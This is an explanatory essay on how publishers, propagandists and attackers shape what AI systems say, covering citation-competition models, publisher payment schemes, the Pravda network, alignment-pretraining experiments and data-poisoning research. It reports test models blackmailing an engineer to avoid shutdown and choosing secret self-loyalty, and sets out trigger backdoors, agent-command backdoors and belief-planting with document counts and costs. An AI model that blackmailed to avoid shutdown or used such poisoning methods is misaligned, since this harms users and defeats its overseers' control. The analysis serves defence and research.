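If all the credit goes to the page closest to the answer, publishers may never stop rewriting. Suppose the credit is worth $100 a month to either of two publishers, who split it if they tie. Each step from a publisher's original page towards the answer costs $30 a month in regular readers who preferred the old page. Anna moves one step and makes a net $70. Bella moves two steps and makes $40, so Anna now loses $30. Anna moves to three steps and makes $10. Bella can't profitably beat that, so she restores her original page. Anna then needs only one step to stay ahead, so she moves back to one. Bella moves to two again, and the cycle repeats.

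Dekel and colleagues prove that publishers must eventually stop rewriting their pages if the platform uses a linear rule, which gives each page credit in proportion to how much closer it is to the answer than the other pages are on average. Every profitable change then raises the same quantity, which can't rise forever. But the proof requires the platform to use every publisher's page in its answer. That may suit a specialist service with a dozen publishers, but ChatGPT selects a few pages from the whole web.

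In their simulations with five publishers, giving all the credit to one page almost never led to a stable outcome, and it left publishers worst off because they had to change their pages so much. Yet it usually gave readers the most relevant answers and citations, so a platform that cares mainly about its users may not want a stable outcome. The model measures only relevance, so a false page does as well as a true one if it is equally close to the answer.

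### Rewarding checkable facts

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulates a platform that defends itself against pages rewritten to win citations. A program rewrites some of the pages, the platform compares the old and new versions and adjusts its defences, and the program rewrites them again. The platform's first defence was to warn the model about suspicious pages. After five rounds on shopping questions, the pages had filled up with unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers were worse than if the program had rewritten nothing.

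Xu and colleagues' remedy is to reward good edits as well as punish bad ones. The platform gives each page the score

suspicion − *λ* × min(*c*max, *cn*),

where *n* is the number of facts that the rewrite makes more prominent and that the old version supports, *c* is the credit for each fact, *c*max is a cap on the credit, and *λ* is the strength of the reward. Pages with lower scores rank higher. A page about earbuds would earn credit for bringing forward their eight-hour battery life, their weight and their resistance to sweat, but not for calling them "expert-recommended".

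Xu and colleagues measure the fraction of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes, and how visible those pages end up compared with before the rewriting. They add the two percentages, and their method gets the best total in all nine combinations of question set and model. Removing suspicious pages altogether did badly because it often reduced the pages' original visibility by about as much as it reduced the visibility gained from manipulation.

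That total is a poor guide, however. Let *g*₀ be the pages' visibility before rewriting, *g*ₐ their visibility after rewriting with no defence, and *g*d their visibility with the defence. The total then simplifies to

(*g*d/*g*₀) × (1 − *g*₀/*g*ₐ),

which can be large only if the rewrites would have gained a lot of visibility with no defence at all. On shopping questions with a small Gemini model, rewrites made under the reward would have gained about 19 percent, and the defence cut this to 2 percent. Under the three rival defences, the rewrites would have gained 1 percent at most, so there was almost nothing to take away. The reward may have led to better pages, or only to more persuasive ones.

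Direct ratings are more informative, and they show a small improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the rewritten pages 0.76 on average under the reward and 0.72 to 0.74 under the other defences. The answers averaged 0.52 under the reward and 0.51 to 0.52 under the other defences. When Xu and colleagues told the rewriting program exactly how the reward worked, the method still beat the warning, but by a smaller margin.

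The check compares a page only with its own earlier version, so a claim that was false from the start counts as supported. A new page has no earlier version and no record of suspicious edits, so Germain's hot dog article would not have been penalized. Letting sellers point to outside evidence would not solve this, because the platform missed many invented claims when the rewriting program could create a supporting page for them.

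### Paying for what a page adds

A platform could also pay publishers for what their pages add to each answer. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, propose using the Shapley value for this. If a search earns the platform *r* and it shares a fraction *β*, page *i* receives

*β* × *r* × *φ*ᵢ / Σ*φ*ⱼ,

where *φ*ᵢ is the page's Shapley value and the sum covers all the retrieved pages. If a search earns 4 cents, the platform shares half, and a page supplies a quarter of the answer's value, the page's owner gets half a cent.

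This takes far less computation than valuing training text, because the model stays the same and only the answer has to be rewritten. Valuing eight pages exactly still takes 255 summaries. Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the work by valuing clusters of similar pages, as Burnat and Davidson proposed for training data. With four clusters, this takes only 15 summaries. A platform could also value the pages in only a sample of searches and use the results to divide its monthly revenue.

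They tested this on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with a language model judging the summaries. Paying all eight reviews equally gave amounts that differed from the Shapley value by more than 150 percent on average, while paying by relevance to the question gave a difference of more than 30 percent. The first figure is inflated by reviews that add almost nothing, because their percentage errors are very large. For example, a review that deserves 2 percent of the money but gets an equal share of 12.5 percent has an error of 525 percent. Still, equal shares clearly reward pages for being retrieved, even if they weren't useful.

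Payment by value gives people a reason to copy the pages that earn the most. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call this "mimicking the winner" and think it would be difficult, because platforms don't reveal how they choose pages. But AI answers cite their sources, so anyone can find the winners by asking questions. A stranger could have a chatbot reword the only guide to a rare orchid and post the result. If the platform retrieved both versions, it would split the money equally between them, as with the copies of Ana's rose guide, and the author would lose half her pay. Clustering wouldn't help her, because a cluster's value is divided equally among its pages.

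Copies of a publisher's page could hurt her more in retrieval than in training, because a chatbot that reads only eight pages may read eight copies and miss the original. The platform could pay the publisher of whichever version it crawled first. But crawlers tend to visit large sites more often than small ones, so a copy on a busy site might be crawled before the original.

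## Who writes to influence what models say, and has it worked?

Publishers who compete for citations usually want visitors or customers, but some people and governments write to change what AI systems tell everyone else, without payment from an AI company. In *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) advised anyone who posts online to think of AI systems as part of the audience, partly to teach them things.

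According to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Cowen also says that writers can leave out background that a model already has, and that they might flatter AI systems in case models give more weight to people who do. He thinks that recording how they think and feel gives writers their best chance of "intellectual immortality", because future models could imitate them. Leaving out background makes an article harder for people to follow, so a writer who does this may lose some human readers.

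The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen goes further, arguing in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop posting are erasing their values and preferences from future models. He thinks early text may matter most, because later models will train partly on what earlier ones produce. He would pay to have his website in training data, so in the notation of the gardening example, he would keep writing even if *p* were negative.

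In *Writing For The AIs*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that writers can inform a model. ChatGPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own posts, though he expects models to write equally good reviews of the evidence within a few years. He doubts that writers can persuade a model. He argues that one essay for atheism would be a tiny fraction of all the writing on religion, and that companies train their models to be neutral on such a sensitive subject. He also thinks a superintelligent model that reasoned about the question independently would get far beyond anything in his essay.

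### One essay among millions

An essay of 3,000 words is about 4,000 tokens, or one part in 1.5 billion of Olmo 3's pretraining text. If a model averaged the opinions in its training data, one essay would make no detectable difference. But on a subject that few people have written about, a single writer may supply much of what a model learns, so Alexander's objection, though strong for religion, is much weaker for obscure subjects. Gwern reports that current models sometimes take on a mentor character based on him, especially in conversations about what language models are. An observer called Janus traces this to Gwern's early posts about GPT-3, written when hardly anyone else was asking what it is like to be such a model. This is one person's interpretation, and confirming it would require training a model without those posts.

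Another way to influence models trained on so much text is to write a great deal more of it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about five thousand novels about AI going well. The idea is that models learn how an AI behaves partly from fiction in which it turns on people, so kinder fiction might make them behave better. *Silicon Morality Plays*, by Silverbook, explains that he had language models write the novels, mostly by reworking existing plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion that stays helpful to the end.

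He then produced 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about invented beings that always help humanity. Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, trained a model on this material and told it that it was one of those beings. In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook calls the results mildly positive. But dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories, and he became "a bit more pessimistic" about fiction as a method.

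Geodesic gave the stories directly to the model, so this experiment doesn't show that flooding the web would work. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook puts the project's total output at about a billion tokens. If all of it had passed Olmo 3's filters, it would have made up 0.017 percent of the pretraining text.

### Does later training override it?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), at Geodesic and elsewhere, tested whether the effect of such text lasts. They trained several versions of a small model on roughly 550 billion tokens each and gave them thousands of choices between a good and a bad action. In one example, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often three versions chose the bad action before and after identical post-training. In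 the test after post-training, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| The same, plus about 1% artificial text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |
| The same, plus about 1% artificial text about badly behaved AI | 51% | Below the ordinary version |

The effect of the good examples therefore persisted after later training. The researchers had written these examples to match the situations in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on a separate set of questions with no matching documents.

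The bad examples had little effect at first, and post-training more than reversed it. Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such text that left the finished model worse. They also trained a version without most of the web's discussion of AI, and before post-training it chose the bad action only 31 percent of the time. So what people write about AI online seems to affect how models behave, at least models of this size.

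Alexander's point about later training probably holds best where a company trains directly on the subject, as with religion. The safety examples in this experiment's post-training mostly dealt with users' harmful requests and had little to do with an AI system seeking power or deceiving its developers, the behaviors the questions tested.

Anthropic has found a similar effect in its own models. In one of its tests, a model that is about to be shut down discovers an engineer's affair and can use it for blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained a model on stories about AI systems acting admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents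 lasted through reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good responses.

Kutasov and colleagues think earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in a test because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The test had the model act on its own with tools such as e-mail, and they think it fell back on patterns from pretraining. If they are right, text from the web matters most in situations that a developer's later training has missed. They suspect the patterns came from science fiction in particular, but their experiment doesn't prove it, because stories about good behaviour could help whatever caused the blackmail.

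The stories also can't account for all the improvement in the models Anthropic sells. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials and that models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so, but Anthropic changed several parts of its training over that period.

In these experiments, the developer chose the text and made sure the model trained on it. Kutasov and colleagues got a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories, about a seventieth of Silverbook's output, because they trained on the stories in a separate stage after pretraining. Someone who posts a novel online can't control whether a developer keeps it or when a model trains on it.

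An outsider may influence models more by persuading a developer to use one text than by publishing thousands. Alexander once met a man, well connected at major AI companies, who was collecting great works of literature and ethics to train models on. The man invited him to recommend a book, but Alexander could not think of one.

### Would a more capable model need it?

Alexander's remaining doubt concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly. It is more convincing for arguments than for facts. A very capable model could work out the main arguments for atheism without his essay, but to know which soil a rare orchid grew in last spring, it would need an observation by someone who was there.

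Values are a harder case. The American Scholar suggests that a writer might still influence a far more intelligent being on simple moral questions that don't depend much on intelligence. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher whom the magazine interviewed, expects human writers to have "a rather uninspiring amount of influence" on models that reason for themselves. Gwern hopes instead that early influence will grow as models help train their successors.

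Some evidence supports the process Gwern describes. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write examples of good advice on ethical problems, check each one against the constitution and rewrite it. A model trained on the results misbehaved about 1 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when the team left out the final rewrite. A model's own judgment can therefore carry over into later training. But Claude was applying Anthropic's constitution, so this is again evidence of a developer's influence rather than an essayist's.

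### The Pravda network

Propagandists have published text in bulk on a larger scale than Silverbook. Pravda, a Moscow-based network, has about 150 web domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Most of these articles are copied. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, shows that they draw mainly on Russian news organizations such as TASS and RIA Novosti.

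Few people read these sites. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that some get only about 1,000 visitors a month, while the website of RT, Russia's state-controlled international channel, gets more than 14.4 million. This is one reason researchers suspect that Pravda's real audience is AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, calls this a deliberate strategy. Its report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that Russian propagandists had the idea, but not that Pravda's owners built the network for that purpose.

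### Why one audit found 33 percent and another 5

Sadeghi and Blachez found that leading chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims 33 percent of the time. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test and found that only 5 percent of answers supported a false claim (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
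| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three kinds of prompt | 13: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked stories, five about claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources |
| Answers | 450, if every chatbot received every prompt | 416, from four runs of each question in Britain and four in Switzerland |
| Supported the false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Published all the questions | No | Yes |

The three easy questions explain little of the gap. Even if all 21 false answers in the smaller audit came from the other ten questions, the false-answer rate on those ten would be only 6.6 percent.

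The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and told the chatbot to list its sources. They say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters. They also say it counted answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. But The Decoder's breakdown of NewsGuard's results counts debunked claims separately, at 48 percent of answers, so this criticism is hard to assess without the full data. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and AI companies had several weeks after its report to fix some of the failures.

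Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users get false answers, because both teams chose questions about known falsehoods. The rate varies with the source of the claim. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos that used claims from a sanctioned Russian organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52 percent rebutted them.

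### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues also recorded which answers cited a Pravda site. Only 34 did, or 8 percent, and four of those used the site to support a false claim. All 34 were answers to NewsGuard's questions or to very specific ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia, and none were answers to the three questions about widely debunked stories.

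The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, or gaps in coverage, which also let a journalist's hot dog article reach chatbots within a day. Many reliable pages cover whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, so a search finds those first. Newspapers rarely write about a fictitious laboratory, so a search may find only the site that invented it or one that copied the claim.

Pravda doesn't seem to target these data voids in particular, since it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that Western newspapers cover heavily. But it can still benefit from them, because its millions of articles will fill some by chance. A user who asks about Armenian laboratories gets the same answer whether or not Pravda meant to fill that gap.

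Data voids also don't explain all the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, but it never cited Pravda. It may have used a page without citing it, found the claim elsewhere or made a mistake. Alyukov and colleagues concede they can't fully rule out such mistakes.

GDI, a group that studies disinformation, later tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large using only data voids, in this case claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media ignore (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). One claim was that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. About 70 percent of each model's answers repeated the contested claim, often with a warning. About 20 percent of all Claude's answers and about 34 percent of all Mistral's presented it as true. Asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral variously reported the capture as fact,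 attributed it to Russia's defence ministry with or without a warning, and found no evidence for it.

GDI then blocked 191 pro-Kremlin sites from Claude's searches. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 comparable answers without the block, and appeared for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before. The sample was small, but one possible reason is that other pages repeat the same claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda pages as sources, so a claim can reach a chatbot through a site that nobody would block.

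Data voids are a poor explanation for the much larger set of citations to Russia's official media. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Pravda accounted for only 1 percent of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

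The answers were generally factual, so these figures don't measure falsehoods and can't be compared with the 33 or 5 percent. But the assistants rarely identified state-owned sources as such. Citations of these sources did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attributed them to how the assistants choose pages rather than to a coordinated campaign. An assistant that searches in Russian will probably find a lot of state media, even when good reporting exists in Latvian or English.

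The European Union blocked RT and its sister outlet Sputnik under sanctions in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots still give users access to the outlets' material.

### Propaganda in training data

Citations are evidence of retrieval. A model influenced by Pravda through training might not link to it, so researchers have to look for the text itself. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the Common Crawl web archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

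That is a thousandfold increase, but 40,000 pages are only about one in 7.5 million of those in Common Crawl. If they survived filtering at the same rate as the pages the Olmo 3 team collected, about 500 would reach a model. The true number could be much lower, because that team removed near-copies and Pravda mostly republishes other people's articles. DFRLab nevertheless expects that so much propaganda on a few subjects will "almost certainly" skew future models. A count of archived pages cannot establish this. However, a few hundred pages could matter on subjects where little else exists, and experiments with planted text suggest that small amounts can sometimes change a model.

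DFRLab also looked for propaganda in a trained model. It gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model produced the rest. The table shows the results.

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | Almost word for word |
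| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its Iraq War documentary | Almost word for word |
| Articles from Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Not reproduced |
| Pravda articles | Not testable, because most are newer than the model's training data |

Common Crawl archived the RT article at least 17 times in 2023, which probably helped the model memorize it. It also archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News that year, apparently without the same effect, so volume alone is evidently not enough. The model may have seen many copies of the RT article, whereas Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages.

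Glassbridge failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archived copies are empty. But the press releases on Glassbridge sites, including CGTN's, don't need the script.

State propaganda has therefore reached a large model through training. The model's answers may not have changed, since a model can memorize an article about biological weapons laboratories and still answer that the claim is false when asked. DFRLab did not test the finished chatbot's answers about the laboratories. There is good evidence that retrieval brings Pravda and Russian state media into chatbots' answers, but no comparable evidence that Pravda has changed a model's answers through training.

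Developers can try to remove propaganda from their data before training starts. Tilde, a Latvian company, blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda when it built a model for 34 European languages, as Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM*. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by subject, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents, probably including some independent reporting on the war that could have made the model's answers more likely to contradict the propaganda.

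## How little planted text changes a model, and does payment raise the risk?

Probably at most a few hundred of Pravda's pages reach a model's training data. Researchers have tested whether so few documents can matter by planting text in the training data of their own models and measuring how much was needed to change the models' behavior. The amount varies greatly with the behavior the text is meant to produce.

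### From a share of the data to a number of documents

In early work, researchers examined whether an outsider could get anything into a training set at all. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large datasets. These datasets were lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after it is listed. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

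In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) then tested how planted text changes a language model. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each. Three of their four attacks used a trigger, a string of characters that ordinary users would never type. A model poisoned this way behaves normally until the trigger appears. One of these attacks was meant to make the model produce gibberish, another to make it repeat its confidential instructions, and the third to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and was meant to change the model's answers for all users, for example about which of two printer brands is better.

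When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, every attack except the one involving harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish trigger survived even at 0.001 percent.

A 0.1 percent share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be 5.9 billion tokens, or 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers always needed a fixed share, poisoning would get harder as training sets grew.

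For at least one kind of trigger, larger models don't take more planted text to change than smaller ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250 the trigger worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

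A likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the planted documents. Clean text about cooking or football doesn't show what should follow the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the association the model has learned. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution.

If the same number of planted documents worked on Olmo 3, they would make up one token in 14 million. Adding more web pages would then give attackers more places to plant documents without requiring them to write more. However, Olmo 3's pretraining mix is 23 times larger than the largest training set in the experiment, and producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the trigger survived realistic post-training. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that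 made the model switch from English to German.

### Harder behaviours need more text

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's computer, and tried to plant a more dangerous behavior in them. They tested two triggers meant to make an agent issue a harmful command. All the models went through full post-training on clean data.

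Hu and colleagues counted a trigger as working on a request if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. At a dose of 0.1 percent, or roughly half a million short documents, the more effective trigger worked on 92.7 percent of requests in a model with 4 billion parameters, and the other worked on 10.5 percent. The more effective trigger's success rate on a single try was about 51 percent.

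With 250 documents, neither trigger ever worked in the models Hu and colleagues tested. With 2,500, the best result, from a single training run, was a trigger that worked on under 2 percent of requests. So 250 documents are not always enough. The comparison with Souly and colleagues is not exact, though, because Hu and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many, and the effect also had to survive post-training.

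Larger models were more vulnerable. The more effective trigger worked on 13 percent of requests in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion. This trend is worrying because commercial models are far larger, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting how vulnerable commercial models would be.

### Why a trigger is easier to plant than a belief

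A planted claim usually competes with other text in the training set. If someone plants text saying that one car brand is more reliable than another, the training set will also contain thousands of reviews by people who disagree, and training on those reviews counteracts the planted text. A claim in a data void, a topic on which little has been written, has less competition and should be easier to plant.

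*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to change a model's belief. The researchers further trained a finished 70-billion-parameter model on generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model typically began to accept a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Less plausible claims took more documents, and the model's belief in blatantly false ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, held up worse under questioning.

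In their main experiments, half the documents in this extra stage of training supported the false claim. No outsider could reach that share in pretraining, so planting a belief there may take more text. But even a small share of planted text can change a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

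In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text mixed with short passages praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested brand preferences by checking how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company. The table shows how much higher this rate was in their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, than in an unpoisoned model.

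| Planted share of training tokens | Rise before instruction training | Rise after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Instruction training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests. Before it, the highest dose raised the rate from 52.5 to 71.5 percent, and a hundredth of that dose had more than half the effect. After it, little of the effect was left at any dose. The remaining 2 or 3 points could be noise, because the test used only three pairs of companies and 20 questions for each pair.

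Instruction training removed more of the effect from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' triggers worked better in larger models. This may be because ordinary questions and answers affect how a model compares products, but clean post-training data never includes the trigger. Instruction training does not reliably remove planted beliefs either. Zhang and colleagues found that these beliefs lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

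### How many comments would reach a training set?

These experiments put the planted text directly into the training data. A real attacker would need a developer's crawlers to collect the text and its filters to keep it. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for comments under articles and blog posts, where strangers can add text to someone else's page. They put the planted comments into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real websites.

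They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

Researchers found comments on 3.4 percent of the 181,857 Common Crawl pages they examined. When a program converted pages with comments into plain text, 71.9 percent of the planted comments remained. Of the pages where the planted comment remained, 5.5 percent passed Olmo 3's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the training data.

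Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about 4 percent of the time and need about 6,300 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider even the larger number of attempts feasible with automated posting.

The true numbers could be much higher. Many sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and other developers use different filters. The comments were also only about 50 tokens long, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would install a trigger.

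Changing a preference would take many more comments. The lowest dose in the table is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of this length. At a 4 percent survival rate, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to reach that dose, and the effect nearly disappeared after instruction training.

### What payment changes

If an AI company opened a marketplace where anyone could submit text, and it accepted half of the submissions, an attacker would need only 500 submissions to place 250 documents. The acceptance rate is an assumption, since no such marketplace has published one. The table compares this route with others.

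| Route | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on pages chosen at random | 0.13% | About 190,000 |
| Comments on pages known to have them | About 4% | About 6,300 |
| Pages on the attacker's own website, if they survive Olmo 3's selection at the average rate | About 1.25% | About 20,000 |
| Marketplace that accepts half of submissions (assumed) | 50% | 500 |
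| Marketplace that accepts one in a hundred (assumed) | 1% | 25,000 |

The marketplace is easier to get into than the comment sections if it accepts more than about one submission in 25. The buyer could still run accepted text through its usual filters, which would raise the number of attempts needed, but a company that has paid for a document will usually want to use it.

The marketplace would also pay the attacker. At the flat rate of $67 per million tokens from the earlier example, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens would earn $28. At the gardener's $150 per guide, they would earn $37,500. Either sum probably matters little to a government or a criminal group that wants control over other people's computers. Such a group would value the access more, along with the feedback sellers get about what a buyer accepts.

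Payment adds to the risk only if it gives outsiders a new way to get planted text into the training data. A developer that keeps training on the open web and also buys text from strangers is exposed to planted text from both sources. A developer that replaces anonymous web pages with articles from established newspapers should be safer, because an outsider would have to get 250 planted articles past the editors.

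Post-training data is a more immediate concern, since developers already buy much of it from contractors. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment on this kind of data and again found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The result held when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They warn that attackers could pose as contractors, but note that few researchers have studied how feasible this is.

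### What a paid channel can add

Getting paid for text usually requires a name and a bank account, which gives investigators a trail that an anonymous comment doesn't. A buyer can also limit how much it takes from any new seller. If the limit were ten documents, an attacker would need 25 accounts to place 250. This is possible, since verified contractor accounts are sold on a black market, but every extra account costs money and may expose the scheme.

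A contract can make the seller liable for planted text. This should discourage a publisher with a reputation and assets to lose, but it will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service using a borrowed identity. The buyer would also have to discover the trigger before it could sue anyone. It could then search its training data for the trigger and look up who had supplied each document containing it.

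Paid collections are also small enough to inspect. If a reviewer earns $45 an hour and spends five minutes on each document, each review costs $3.75. Checking a million purchased documents would then cost $3.75 million, while checking all 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix would cost nearly $12 billion.

Whether a buyer will pay for such checks depends on the price of the text. Spending $3.75 to check a $150 guide is reasonable, but nobody would spend it on an article that earns 9 cents. A marketplace for cheap bulk text would therefore probably rely on automatic checks, and it would probably also attract the most unknown sellers.

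### Filters and duplicate removal

Automatic filters work best against text that looks strange, such as gibberish. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite planted text, as some developers do with training data. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims survived. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss planted text written in fluent English.

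The best evidence on contributed text comes from *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested several filters, including a language model acting as a judge, on post-training examples supplied by outsiders. Most versions of the filters caught none of the planted examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoning can survive screening of the training data, and its tests included defenders who knew exactly how the attack worked.

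Partial filtering is also less useful when an attack needs a constant number of documents. A filter that catches 90 percent of planted documents would leave 25 out of 250, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But an attacker who planted 2,500 would still get 250 through. Producing ten times as many documents is a real obstacle for someone working by hand, but a minor one with a language model.

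Removing duplicates helps even less. When Graf and colleagues added a step that removed duplicate documents, just as many planted comments survived, because each was on a different page. In a marketplace, clustering similar works would not stop a seller who wrote 250 different ones. Slocum and colleagues spent between $16 and $80 to generate 40,000 varied documents, so 250 would cost less than a dollar.

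### Records of origin and delays

A record of origin shows where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Carlini and colleagues recommended storing a digital fingerprint of each item when it enters a dataset, so that anyone who downloads it later can detect a replacement. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in their study adopted the idea. But a fingerprint can't show whether the original was already deceptive when it was added.

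Developers can also use a text's origin to decide how much to trust it. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the article above them, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Developers have to make this judgment because training may not teach the model to make it. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, or removed them, training on the documents instilled the false claims about as effectively as before.

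Records of who supplied the data are most useful after someone discovers an attack, because a developer can then find everything the same seller supplied, remove it and retrain. Keeping these records is straightforward for a few hundred publishers but much harder for billions of web pages. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, lists verifying the origin of data at scale as a problem that still needs research.

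Delaying payment would do little to prevent poisoning. If a marketplace held back a seller's money for a year while it looked for problems, the wait would discourage people who sell filler, but someone who wants to control a model can wait for $28 or do without it. The delay would mostly hurt honest freelancers who need the money for rent.

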